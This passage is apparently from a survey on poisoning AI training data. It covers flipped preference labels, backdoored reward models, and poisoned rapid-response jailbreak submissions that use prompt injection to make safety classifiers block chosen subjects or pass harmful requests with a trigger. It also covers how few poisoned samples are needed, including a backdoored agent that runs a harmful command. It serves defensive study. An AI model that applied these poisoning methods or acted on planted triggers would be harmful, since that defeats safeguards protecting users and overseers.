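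These tests used direct preference optimisation and let the whole language model change, so the theory's guarantee did not apply exactly. On the larger dataset, the attack was also weaker with fewer flips. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models, wrote answers that were 55% longer on average after the original attack, but only 27% longer after the version with 30% fewer flips. The results on the 74,000-pair dataset are better evidence for the method, because the answers there were about as long as after the original attack, or longer.

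Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, when the features are fixed, richer features can raise the minimum number of flips but never lower it. This favours larger reward models, but the guarantee does not hold when training can change the features, as it usually does. The number of suspicious labels is a poor measure of the damage because a small set of flips can have the same effect as a larger one.

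### Backdoors in reward models

In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) present what they call the first backdoor attack on language models trained with reinforcement learning. They used 50,000 film reviews in place of human preferences and poisoned 10% of the data for a small reward model, DistilBERT. The backdoor worked in 97.2% of tests, and accuracy on clean data was 92.5%, compared with 92.7% for an unpoisoned model.

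The study is mostly of historical interest. Its task was to judge whether film reviews are positive, which is much clearer than which of two chatbot answers is better, and the attacker controlled the whole training process and handed the finished reward model to the victim. Rando and Tramèr later planted a backdoor through real preference comparisons. The finding about clean accuracy has held up, for example in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), which tested backdoors in reward models with several architectures.

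A trigger is easier to find if ordinary users also type it. In a second experiment, *RLHFPoison* flipped labels only on prompts containing a common question word. The table compares the reward models on test prompts with and without that word.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer scores higher, with trigger | 32.9% | 64.8% |
| Longer answer scores higher, without trigger | 43.6% | 44.3% |
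| Safer answer scores higher, with trigger | 71.0% | 60.2% |
| Safer answer scores higher, without trigger | 69.7% | 70.1% |

Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained the word, so an average over all of them would hide most of the damage. A developer who broke the results down by prompt wording would see safety accuracy fall by almost 11 points on one group. This check can't find a secret phrase that isn't in the test data.

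### Clean-label poisoning

The gradient argument helps explain why clean-label poisoning is difficult. If the reward model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 3, that pair's gradient is scaled by only 0.05. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* similarly argues that when a text already fits its label, training a classifier on it does little to link the label to the trigger.

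*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on reward models for image generators. The reward model judged images using CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. The researchers altered harmless-looking images so that CLIP represented them much like images with a feature the attacker wanted to promote. An annotator would see a normal picture and prefer it for ordinary reasons, but the reward model would learn to favour the hidden feature.

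The attack added up to about 390 poisoned pairs to 13,000 clean ones, or 3% of the clean total. It succeeded if the image generator trained with the reward model produced the chosen feature, such as glasses on an old person. An unpoisoned generator added the glasses in 11% of images. With openly visible poison, the rate rose to between 92% and 100%, depending on which model had made the poisoned images. With disguised images, it was between 73% and 83%.

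Disguising the poison therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points. The visible version was also less reliable than these figures suggest. Its success rate on newly written prompts ranged from 6% to 90% across three goals and two image generators.

The evidence that reviewers would miss the altered images is fairly weak. Duan and colleagues relied on example pictures and numerical measures of similarity, and reported no test with human reviewers. It is also unclear how much of this applies to text, where small changes are much harder to hide from a reader. A defender of an image reward model can compare CLIP's description of each image with an unrelated model's and inspect the images where the two descriptions differ. Duan and colleagues suggested such checks but didn't test them.

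### Comparing the three methods

| | Flipped labels | Added pairs | Clean-label pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Labels on existing pairs | A way to insert prompts, answers and labels | A way to submit answers for others to label |
| Strength | Weak if random, strong if concentrated | Usually strong, since the attacker also writes the texts | Usually weaker |
| What a reviewer sees | Genuine texts with debatable labels | New texts, often with a shared subject or feature | Labels that look right |
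| Where to look | Accuracy by subject, repeated answers, individual annotators | The source of each pair, and groups of similar texts | Preferences of the trained model that the labels don't explain |

Flipping labels requires the least access, but it works only on comparisons already in the dataset. An attacker who adds pairs can choose their content, and Baumgärtner and colleagues did this to promote subjects of their choice. However, the attacker has to get the new texts from some source. A record of each pair's source would let a defender remove a suspicious batch completely, whereas flipped labels are scattered through data the developer wants to keep.

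*HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that handle both images and text, notes that checks for inconsistent labels are less effective against clean-label poisoning, but that these attacks are also generally weaker. A developer with a limited budget should usually address flipped and added pairs first, unless strangers can submit answers but cannot control the labels.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rule-based rewards, in which a program checks each answer, involves no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. This is an advantage for tasks such as mathematics, but developers still need learned judgments for qualities such as tone or helpfulness.

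### How honest disagreement hides flipped labels

The clean reward model in *RLHFPoison* agreed with 69.9% of the test labels. In a set of 10,000 pairs, a model like that would disagree with about 3,000 labels, some because annotators have different opinions and some because the model is wrong. An attacker who flips 0.3% of the labels adds at most 30 disagreements. A reviewer who read every disagreement would find, at best, about one poisoned label in a hundred, or one in seven if the attacker flipped 5%.

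Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop in accuracy of more than 10% need not make people distrust a preference dataset, because they can attribute it to annotators disagreeing a lot. Falling below a fixed accuracy threshold is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. Flipped labels are easier to spot on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether an answer gives plainly dangerous instructions, so these are good pairs for a reviewer to start with.

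A defender can also compare annotators' labels on each subject. Suppose several people label each pair, and an honest annotator agrees with the majority 70% of the time. One annotator labels 1,000 pairs, 40 of them about a particular company, and reverses every label on those 40. Their expected agreement on the company falls from 28 pairs to 12. This drop is more than five standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even if the defender checks thousands of combinations of annotator and subject. Over all 1,000 pairs, their expected agreement falls only from 700 to 684, which is well within ordinary variation.

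The check doesn't work if each person labels only a few pairs on a subject. It also can't show intent, because an annotator who sincerely dislikes the company would produce the same numbers. The developer can repair the data, whether or not the bias was deliberate, by giving those 40 pairs to other annotators and using their labels instead.

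## Recognising poisoned moderation data in a safety classifier

Poisoning can make a safety classifier block harmless text or pass harmful text, and the two errors come to light in different ways.

When a poisoned classifier flags harmless text, users complain. Somebody usually notices eventually, even if the attacker limits the false alarms to one subject, format or company name, which a test on general conversations may miss. Harmful text that the classifier passes is harder to discover, because the sender may be the only person who knows about it.

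| | Blocks harmless text | Passes harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | Users who write about the affected subject | Often only the attacker |
| Typical sign | Flags rise sharply for one subject, format or name | Missed requests share a harmless feature |
| Useful test | Harmless questions sorted by subject and format | Harmful requests combined with harmless subjects |
| Innocent explanation | Retraining made the classifier stricter about related subjects | Someone found a new jailbreak |

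### How false alarms let harmful requests through

Blocking harmless text can lead the operator to raise the classifier's threshold for blocking, which also lets more harmful requests through, sometimes many more.

Suppose a classifier handles one million requests, including 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 harmless questions about law. At first it flags 0.1% of harmless requests and catches 95% of harmful ones. Someone then poisons it so that it flags 98% of the law questions, the rate Huang and colleagues reached in one of their attacks. The table shows what happens if the operator responds only by raising the threshold, assuming that the scores of harmful requests, law questions and all other requests follow bell curves of equal width.

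| | False alarms | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 1,000 | 950 |
| After poisoning, same threshold | 20,600 | 950 |
| Threshold raised until half the law questions pass | 10,000 | 340 |
| Threshold raised until false alarms return to normal | 1,000 | 20 |

The losses are so large because the poisoned law questions now score slightly higher than a typical harmful request, so any threshold that lets most of these questions through also lets most harmful requests through. Real scores won't follow neat bell curves, so the last two rows only illustrate the direction and possible size of the effect.

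The operator could sort the false alarms by subject, which would show that about 95% of them concern law, and go back to the previous classifier while someone inspects the new training data. Exempting law questions from the check would also stop the complaints, but anyone could then get a harmful request through by presenting it as a legal question.

### Poisoned spam filters

Spam filters provided early evidence for both the attack and the threshold effect. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that attackers could write the body of a message, but that the filter would always be trained on it as spam. People whose jailbreaks end up in a safety classifier's training data are in much the same position.

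SpamBayes gave each word a score based on how often it appeared in each kind of mail:

score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

A score near 1 indicates spam. The following example leaves out the filter's adjustment that pulled the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing that word, its score rises to 0.91. A common word that appears in 50 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises its score only to 0.23. The attack therefore affects uncommon words most, because the filter has few unpoisoned messages containing them.

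With 101 poisoned messages, or 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than 1% suggests because the poisoned messages were very long. At a poison rate of 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A developer who tracks only the number of samples from each source could overlook how much of the text was poisoned.

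Nelson and colleagues also tried to block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's verdict 60% of the time. The attack used 300 poisoned messages alongside 5,000 ordinary ones, and the test covered only 20 target messages.

They then had the filter set new thresholds from its own data to try to undo the broad attack. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it also marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even at a poison rate of 1%. This is direct evidence that adjusting the threshold can trade one failure for the other. Huang and colleagues warn of the same effect in modern safety classifiers, but they did not measure how many more jailbreaks a looser threshold would let through.

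Operators of language models face pressure over false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic had changed its biology safeguards by August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In its tests after the change, about 85% fewer biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

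False alarms led to a major change in only about two months, although no poisoning was involved. A company can reduce false alarms without weakening its protection, for example by training on better data, but there can be a trade-off between the two. Anthropic also described this trade-off in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), where it warned that its deployed classifiers might be less robust than the ones outsiders had tested, partly because it was aiming for a lower false positive rate.

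### How rapid response multiplies an outsider's influence

Retraining a classifier on variants of newly caught jailbreaks, as described earlier, is called rapid response. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed it in *Rapid Response* (2024). In their version, the variants ask for different harmful things, and the classifier trains on them together with ordinary harmless requests.

In tests, the best classifier reduced the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240 after seeing one example of each. It reduced the success rate of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of tests, the average success rate fell from about 12% without variants to 1.3% with 1,000 variants of each kind.

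Anthropic has adopted the method. In its own test, training a classifier on variants of older jailbreak attempts cut the success rate of newer ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three ways the company finds jailbreaks, all of which bring in text written by outsiders: it pays people to report them, monitors its own traffic, and works with firms that watch public forums and black markets.

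The number of training samples that one submission produces is roughly

variants written / jailbreaks caught.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to write 3,000 variants of 900 jailbreaks, or about 3.3 samples per jailbreak. At that rate, the 18 poisoned jailbreaks mentioned earlier produced at most about 60 poisoned samples, or 1% of a training set that also included 3,000 harmless requests. The attack did not work every time the model wrote a variant, so some of those samples may not have been poisoned.

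According to the paper's closing remarks, one submission can expand into hundreds of samples. Its experiments expanded submissions far less, but this could happen when the developer has few examples. If a developer has caught five jailbreaks of a new kind and generates 1,000 variants from them, each jailbreak accounts for 200 samples. An outsider therefore has the most influence just after a new kind of jailbreak appears, which is also when the developer is in the greatest hurry.

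The attack's strength came mainly from prompt injection rather than multiplication: the poisoned submissions contained instructions to the model that wrote the variants. When the injection worked, the model wrote harmless text of the attacker's choosing, which entered the training set labelled "unsafe". In attacks on product names, the full attack made the classifier flag about 95% of the targeted texts, compared with only 6% to 9.5% for versions without prompt injection. A developer should therefore worry more about whether a submission can control what the model writes than about how many variants it produces.

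Checking that each submission was a real jailbreak did not reveal the poisoning. An automated check judged 97% of the poisoned submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. The visibly wrong labels are on the texts that the model wrote from the submissions, so reviewers should check those texts instead.

Rapid response can also produce the threshold effect without anyone deciding to loosen the classifier. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after retraining so that the system refused the same share of requests as before. If poisoning caused false alarms on all kinds of requests, this rule would raise the threshold. But an attack on one rare subject would barely change the overall share, so the threshold would stay where it was and the classifier would keep blocking that subject.

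### False alarms on chosen subjects

Huang and colleagues tested their attacks mainly on Llama Guard 4. The table shows the share of harmless texts that the classifier flagged after they poisoned about 1% of its training data. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none.

| Target | Targeted texts flagged | Effect on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in other formats |
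| JSON, a format for structured data | 100% | Under 8% in other formats |
| Plain-text questions | 91% | Under 2% in other formats |
| Professional law | 98% | 8% to 28% in international law, at most 10% in unrelated subjects |
| Econometrics | 96% | Spread to other quantitative subjects |
| International law | 75% | Little |
| Machine learning | 73% | Varied by subject |
| High-school biology | 47% | Varied by subject |
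| The name "ChatGPT" | 95% | Under 12% for texts naming Claude or Gemini |

Across the five academic subjects, the classifier flagged an average of 78% of the targeted questions and 4.7% of the others. The biology result shows that the attack can be much less effective on some subjects, but blocking nearly half of all school biology questions would still be a serious problem for a service.

The damage sometimes spread beyond the target. With a different training setting, an attack on the name "Gemini" made the classifier flag 98% of texts that mentioned it, but also 47% of those that mentioned Claude and 56% of those that mentioned ChatGPT. Attackers don't control the developer's training settings, so they can't be sure how noticeable their attack will be.

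In one experiment, the poisoned classifier flagged every task in a set of programming problems but none of the general user requests, so testing it only on general requests would have missed the attack.

The remedy requires few questions, because a clean classifier flags almost nothing in these tests. Ten harmless questions on each of 100 subjects come to only 1,000. If poisoning caused the classifier to flag 47% of the questions on one subject, as in the biology attack, there would be about a 0.2% chance that all ten passed. The developer should repeat some questions in different formats and include the names of well-known companies and products. This test won't catch an attack on a subject or name the developer didn't include.

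Huang and colleagues also tried to cause false alarms on ordinary requests of every kind. In their detailed results, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of such requests at a poison rate of 5%, while a clean classifier flagged 0.8% to 3.2%. Elsewhere they report up to 88% at a poison rate of 1%, which is hard to reconcile with those results. Either false alarm rate would make the attack obvious, and a developer who ran even a basic test would probably not release the classifier.

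Smaller increases are harder to interpret, because retraining on unpoisoned data also causes false alarms. In Anthropic's test of rapid response, the share of advanced biology questions that the classifier flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought the classifier had probably become stricter about biology in general. Such errors should mostly affect subjects close to the dangerous ones, so a sudden rise in flagged law questions after an update about biological weapons is more suspicious than a small rise in flagged biology questions.

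### Harmful requests that pass

The second attack in *Rapid Poison* planted a backdoor even though every poisoned sample was labelled "unsafe". The classifier learned to treat a harmless subject as a sign of safety, so it let through harmful requests that mentioned that subject.

The table shows how often harmful requests got through when the researchers added the trigger. They used 100 plain harmful requests and 150 jailbreaks of each kind.

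| Trigger | Plain harmful requests passed | Jailbreaks passed |
|---|---|---|
| A request about creative AI tools | 96% | Varied by kind |
| A writing style, short version | 73% | 22% to 66% for two kinds, 0% for requests in code |
| A writing style, longer version | 98% | 41% to 67% |
| A well-known fictional world | 87% | 55% for the one kind reported |

A clean classifier passed 6% of the plain requests containing the fictional trigger and none of the jailbreaks. The attack was less reliable on jailbreaks than on plain requests. In another test, where the poison entered through a different kind of jailbreak, the success rate was 89% on plain requests but as low as 18% on one kind of jailbreak. Huang and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that their attacks flip nearly all target labels. In the published version, they describe the flipping as "substantial and in some cases near-complete",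 which fits these results better.

Jailbreaks matter here because the language model is also trained to refuse plain harmful requests, even if the classifier misses them. The 96% figure measures only how often the classifier failed. The researchers did not report how often a protected model then gave a harmful answer.

Related wording that had never appeared in training also activated the backdoor. When the trigger about creative AI tools was changed to name a different product, the classifier passed 98% of plain harmful requests. Neither an attacker nor a tester therefore needs the exact phrase. A developer could, in principle, take harmful requests that the classifier normally blocks, combine each with many harmless subjects, and look for a subject that lets unusually many through. Random text of the same length would be a useful comparison, since any addition might change the verdict a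 little.

Huang and colleagues used such a comparison to examine the classifier's internal activity. In its later layers, adding the trigger made harmful requests look more like harmless ones, while adding random text made little difference. But they already knew the trigger and did not test whether a search could find an unknown one. Counting how often subjects appear in the training data would be a poor substitute for such a search, because the fictional world appeared in at most three of the harmless training conversations.

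The backdoor also worked in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier with 86 million parameters. For this test, the researchers put the poisoned samples directly into the training data, without having a language model write variants. With Llama Guard 4, direct insertion let through 94% to 100% of jailbreaks but only 62% to 63% of plain harmful requests. The weakness therefore extends beyond rapid response, and an insider or a careless data supplier could introduce the same samples.

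Both classifiers come from Meta, and both experiments used small training sets. The researchers did not test Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Sixty samples would be a much smaller share of a large company's training data, so these results don't show that 18 submissions would be enough to poison a deployed system.

### Speed, generalisation and resistance to poisoning

Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation, strong generalisation and resistance to poisoned data. The step that generates many samples from a few jailbreaks also multiplies the poisoned ones. A classifier that generalises from a few examples can also learn a false rule from them, as happened when the backdoor worked on wording that wasn't in the training data. This conclusion is an interpretation of experiments on one kind of system, which don't prove that every system faces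 the same trade-off.

One of their own results counts against it. When they repeated the attack on professional law using a data-writing model trained to ignore instructions hidden in text, the share of harmless law questions flagged fell from 98% to 0%. They tested this defence against only one attack and expect that a more adaptable attacker could get around it. Even so, the classifier's developer could switch to such a model without delaying a new classifier.

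The change might weaken the classifier if the hardened model wrote less useful variants. Huang and colleagues suspect that specialised models would be worse at writing them than the best general ones, but they don't report how well the resulting classifier blocked new jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could be small. They got their main results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the hardened model is a modified Llama of the same size. Successful attacks fell by about 40% when they replaced their weakest data-writing model with their strongest, but by almost 90% when they added more variants.

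A fast response also leaves more time for checking than the claim implies. Anthropic needed less than an hour to build a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but said that deployment could take days. Two people each reading one text a minute could read 900 submitted jailbreaks in about a working day. They could inspect a sample of the generated variants in the same period. The choice would be harder if a jailbreak were so dangerous that a company had to respond within hours, but the company could then release the new classifier as a temporary measure and check the data before making it permanent.

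The conflict between generalisation and resistance to poisoning is harder to dismiss. Developers want classifiers that can learn from one example of a new jailbreak, but none of these studies showed how to keep that ability while preventing a classifier from learning from 60 poisoned samples. Hardening the data-writing model can't protect a classifier from poisoned samples that arrive by another route, since direct insertion planted the backdoor without any such model.

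## Estimating how many poisoned samples do damage

The attacks in *Rapid Poison* used about 60 poisoned samples, or 1% of a training set of 6,000. A developer with 600,000 samples can't tell from this whether an attacker would again need about 60, or 1% of the larger set, which is 6,000. Collecting more clean data gives little protection if the required number is fixed, but it is a defence if the number grows with the training set, because the attacker then has to poison more samples.

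### A backdoor from 32 samples

Bowers and colleagues tested this directly by varying both the size of the training set and the number of poisoned samples. They trained classifiers for biological harm, based on the open model Qwen3 8B, on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 samples. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned samples to each training set. These were harmful questions that began with the secret phrase and were labeled "harmless". With 32 poisoned samples, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time at all three sizes.

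Those 32 samples were 0.4% of the smallest training set and 0.1% of the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the data, it would have needed about 130 samples in the largest set. The experiment therefore shows that the number needed doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the training set. It can't rule out slower growth, because the largest set was only about four times the size of the smallest and the researchers tried only three numbers of poisoned samples.

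Anthropic's internal classifier was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model. It let through all 100 harmful test requests when trained with 128 poisoned samples, and 67 of them when trained with 32. Each result comes from a single training run. Sampling error on 100 requests alone gives the 67% figure a range of about 57% to 75%, and a second run with 32 samples might have given a very different result.

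The evidence that ordinary robustness tests could show little change comes from fixed sets of jailbreaks. People who adapt their attacks as they go might have found a weakness that these sets missed. Bowers and colleagues also used only one trigger, and its wording implied that the text should not be flagged. A language model may already tend to follow such wording, so a meaningless phrase could need more than 32 poisoned samples to work as a trigger.

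If the number of poisoned samples needed to do damage stays fixed, manual review also becomes less effective as the dataset grows. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 random samples and would recognise any poisoned one. With 32 poisoned samples among 33,000, the chance of finding at least one is about 63%. With the same 32 among 330,000, it falls to about 9%.

### A model with one feature

A very simple classifier shows why the amount of clean data might not matter. Suppose it looks only at whether a text contains a certain phrase. It sets x = 1 if the phrase is there and x = 0 if not, and calculates

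P(safe) = σ(wx),

where w is a weight that it learns. In the training data, k texts with the phrase have the label "safe" and c texts with the phrase have the label "unsafe". As with flipped labels in a reward model, the two groups push the weight in opposite directions, and it settles where the pushes balance:

k(1 − σ(w)) = cσ(w), so σ(w) = k / (k + c) and w = log(k/c).

All other texts have x = 0, so changing w does not affect them. The fitted weight would be the same whether there were a thousand of them or a million.

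Suppose an attacker adds 20 poisoned texts, and five honest texts with the phrase are labelled "unsafe". The weight is log(20/5), or about 1.39, and the classifier gives a text with the phrase an 80% chance of being safe. If there are 200 honest texts instead of five, the weight is log(20/200), or about −2.30, and the chance falls to 9%. The attacker would need 800 poisoned texts to get back to 80%.

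Whether the count or the rate matters therefore depends on how common the trigger is in honest data. A secret phrase never appears in honest data, so c stays at zero however much the developer collects. A subject such as chemistry appears in a fairly constant share of the data. If 1% of honest samples contain the trigger and have the label "unsafe", c is 300 in a training set of 30,000 and 3,000 in a set of 300,000. The attacker has to add poisoned samples in proportion, so the rate is the better guide for triggers like this.

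The same formula works for a reward model that scores answers by a single feature. Here, k is the number of pairs in which the answer with the feature wins against one without it, and c is the number in which it loses. Honest preferences usually include both wins and losses for a common feature, so c is rarely zero.

Another experiment by Bowers and colleagues supports the idea that counterexamples matter. For each poisoned sample, they added a correctly labelled harmful question that began with a slightly altered version of the trigger phrase. The attack on the Qwen classifier then needed 256 poisoned samples instead of 32. Adding other kinds of prompt injection, also correctly labelled, to 1% of the training data left the number at about 32. Correctly labelled data seems to make poisoning harder only when it closely resembles the trigger.

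This result also shows a limit of the one-feature model. In that model, equal numbers of poisoned samples and counterexamples would give a weight of log(1), or zero, and no backdoor. The real classifier could tell the two phrases apart, but it needed more examples to learn the difference. The experiment on Haiku 4.5 also included altered phrases, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 32 samples that were enough for Qwen without them.

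### How training changes the answer

When c is zero, the formula gives an infinite weight. In practice, training stops before that, so the weight depends on how strongly the poisoned samples push it up. Developers usually train on small batches. With learning rate η, batch size b and E passes over the data, the total push from k poisoned samples in the one-feature model is at most

ηkE / b.

The size of the training set, n, does not appear. A larger set spreads the poisoned samples over more batches, but the model still trains on each of them once per pass. But if the developer puts all the data into a single batch, b equals n and the push is proportional to the poison rate, k/n.

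In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of difference in Llama 3 8B. They doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned samples the same. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when they trained on all the data at once, but was as high as 71% in individual runs with small batches. The formula would explain this difference, although the small-batch results varied a lot from run to run.

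Weight penalties can also make the rate matter. If a developer penalises large weights and averages the loss over all the data, each poisoned sample counts for less as the dataset grows, while the penalty stays the same. The one-feature model is therefore a reason to expect a nearly constant count under common training methods, but not a guarantee.

### Much larger training sets

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a far wider range of sizes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the earlier figure of 250 poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

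The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. This is strong evidence that the attack does not require poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, at least when the behaviour is simple and the trigger is otherwise absent from the data.

They found much the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train a judge. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to get above 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. They also taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests. The following curve fitted those results well, with k the number of poisoned samples and n the size of the dataset:

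success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

According to this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor basis for predicting how many would be needed in a dataset of ten million.

Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. The expression ηkE / b correctly predicts an increase, but a sixteenfold one, so it is only a rough guide for a real language model. Poisoned samples worked best when they were scattered through the training set, and were mostly ineffective when they all came at the start.

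### Behaviour that takes more samples

A backdoor can need many more samples than these results suggest. *SilentCall* taught an agent based on Qwen3-4B to add a harmful command to its normal work when it saw a certain kind of date. Its 161 training runs each used 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 ordinary ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that threshold, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

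The agent had to write a specific command, while a safety classifier only has to change one number. The ordinary conversations also closely resembled the poisoned ones and contained dates of their own, so they may have acted as counterexamples, like the altered phrases in the classifier experiment. Either difference could explain the high threshold, but the study didn't test them separately.

*SilentCall* concludes that the count matters and that grouping the runs by poison rate gives no steady trend. Its own figures are less clear.

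| Poison rate | Runs with a backdoor | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Apart from one dip, success rises with the poisoning rate, partly because runs with more poisoned conversations also tended to have a higher rate. The failures at 49% are good evidence that a high rate isn't enough. But the amount of ordinary data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence than the pretraining experiments that the number of poisoned conversations needed stays the same as ordinary data grows.

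The rate did affect how noticeable the backdoor was. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber ordinary ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models ran the harmful command on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When they did outnumber ordinary ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Ordinary tests would have a good chance of exposing the attack in the other 20.

Chance can have a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 ordinary conversations differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the data, among other things. The backdoor worked 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of the time. A single result, such as the 67 out of 100 on Haiku 4.5, might therefore have been quite different with another seed.

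### The choice of samples

Researchers usually pick the samples they poison at random, but an attacker may be able to pick more effective ones. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the poison count fixed, and changed only which samples they poisoned. Across three tasks on Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

In their larger experiments, each model learned from about 900 to 1,000 clean samples and five or nine poisoned ones.

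| What the trigger should cause | Poison count | Random choice, average | Selected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 9 | 20% | 80% |
| Writing a fixed command | 9 | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to a harmful request | 5 | 34% | 58% |

These counts are very low partly because the model went through the data 100 times, so nine samples may not be enough to poison a classifier that sees its data once or twice. The researchers also deliberately chose poison counts at which the attack was just starting to work, where the choice of samples should matter most. With a few hundred poisoned samples, random and selected sets might do equally well.

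Selecting the samples took about 1,500 small training runs. An anonymous chatbot user probably couldn't do these on the developer's own model, but someone could do them on a similar open model. Sets selected for Llama beat random ones on six of nine other models for two of the tasks, and on four of nine for the third. A test with random samples may therefore overestimate how many samples a careful attacker needs.

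### Results in which the rate matters

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, trained language models directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The poisoned pairs taught the models to mention a particular company or politician when the prompt contained a trigger. As the poison rate rose from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of how often the name appeared rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 8B and one company, the fitted equation was

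log f = 143r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that name the company and r is the poison rate as a fraction. The formula gives the following values.

| Poison rate | Answers naming the company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

For this model and company, the equation implies that little changes below 1% poison and that most of the change comes between 3% and 5%. This is almost the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour.

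The result also doesn't show that the rate matters more than the count. The researchers changed the rate in a single dataset, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with it. They would have seen the same curve if only the count mattered. To separate the two, they would have had to repeat the experiment with more clean data.

Their other results show why one number should not be used for every model. At a poison rate of 3%, the average increase in how often the chosen names appeared ranged from less than 1 percentage point to about 82 across 22 models. Changing only the trigger moved the result for Llama 3 8B from 5 points to 97. Triggers that fitted badly with the surrounding text tended to work best. The one-feature model predicts this because honest data contains few counterexamples to such triggers.

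The poison rate matters more in theoretical work. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies how strong a trigger must be at a given poison rate r. The required strength grows in proportion to 1/√r in a linear classifier, but only 1/r^(1/4) in a small model that can also learn a new feature from the data. If the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, and the other model needs one about three times as strong.

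They present this as consistent with the nearly constant counts in large language models, but it explains them only in part. In the theory, a trigger of fixed strength requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the dataset. If the number of poisoned samples stays the same while the dataset becomes 20 times as large, the trigger has to be about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and did not need to strengthen it for larger datasets. A likely reason is that every clean sample in the theory contains some random variation in the direction of the trigger, so clean data always supplies something like counterexamples, which it does not do for a secret phrase.

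### When one sample is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough, if it is extreme enough. In their main result for linear classifiers, a sample is a list of numbers, and its length r measures how extreme it is. The backdoor is almost certain to work if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

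Here n is the size of the training set, R is the length of the longest clean sample, and C sets how much the training data counts compared with a penalty on large weights. The overlap τ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely any clean sample points in the same direction as the poisoned one.

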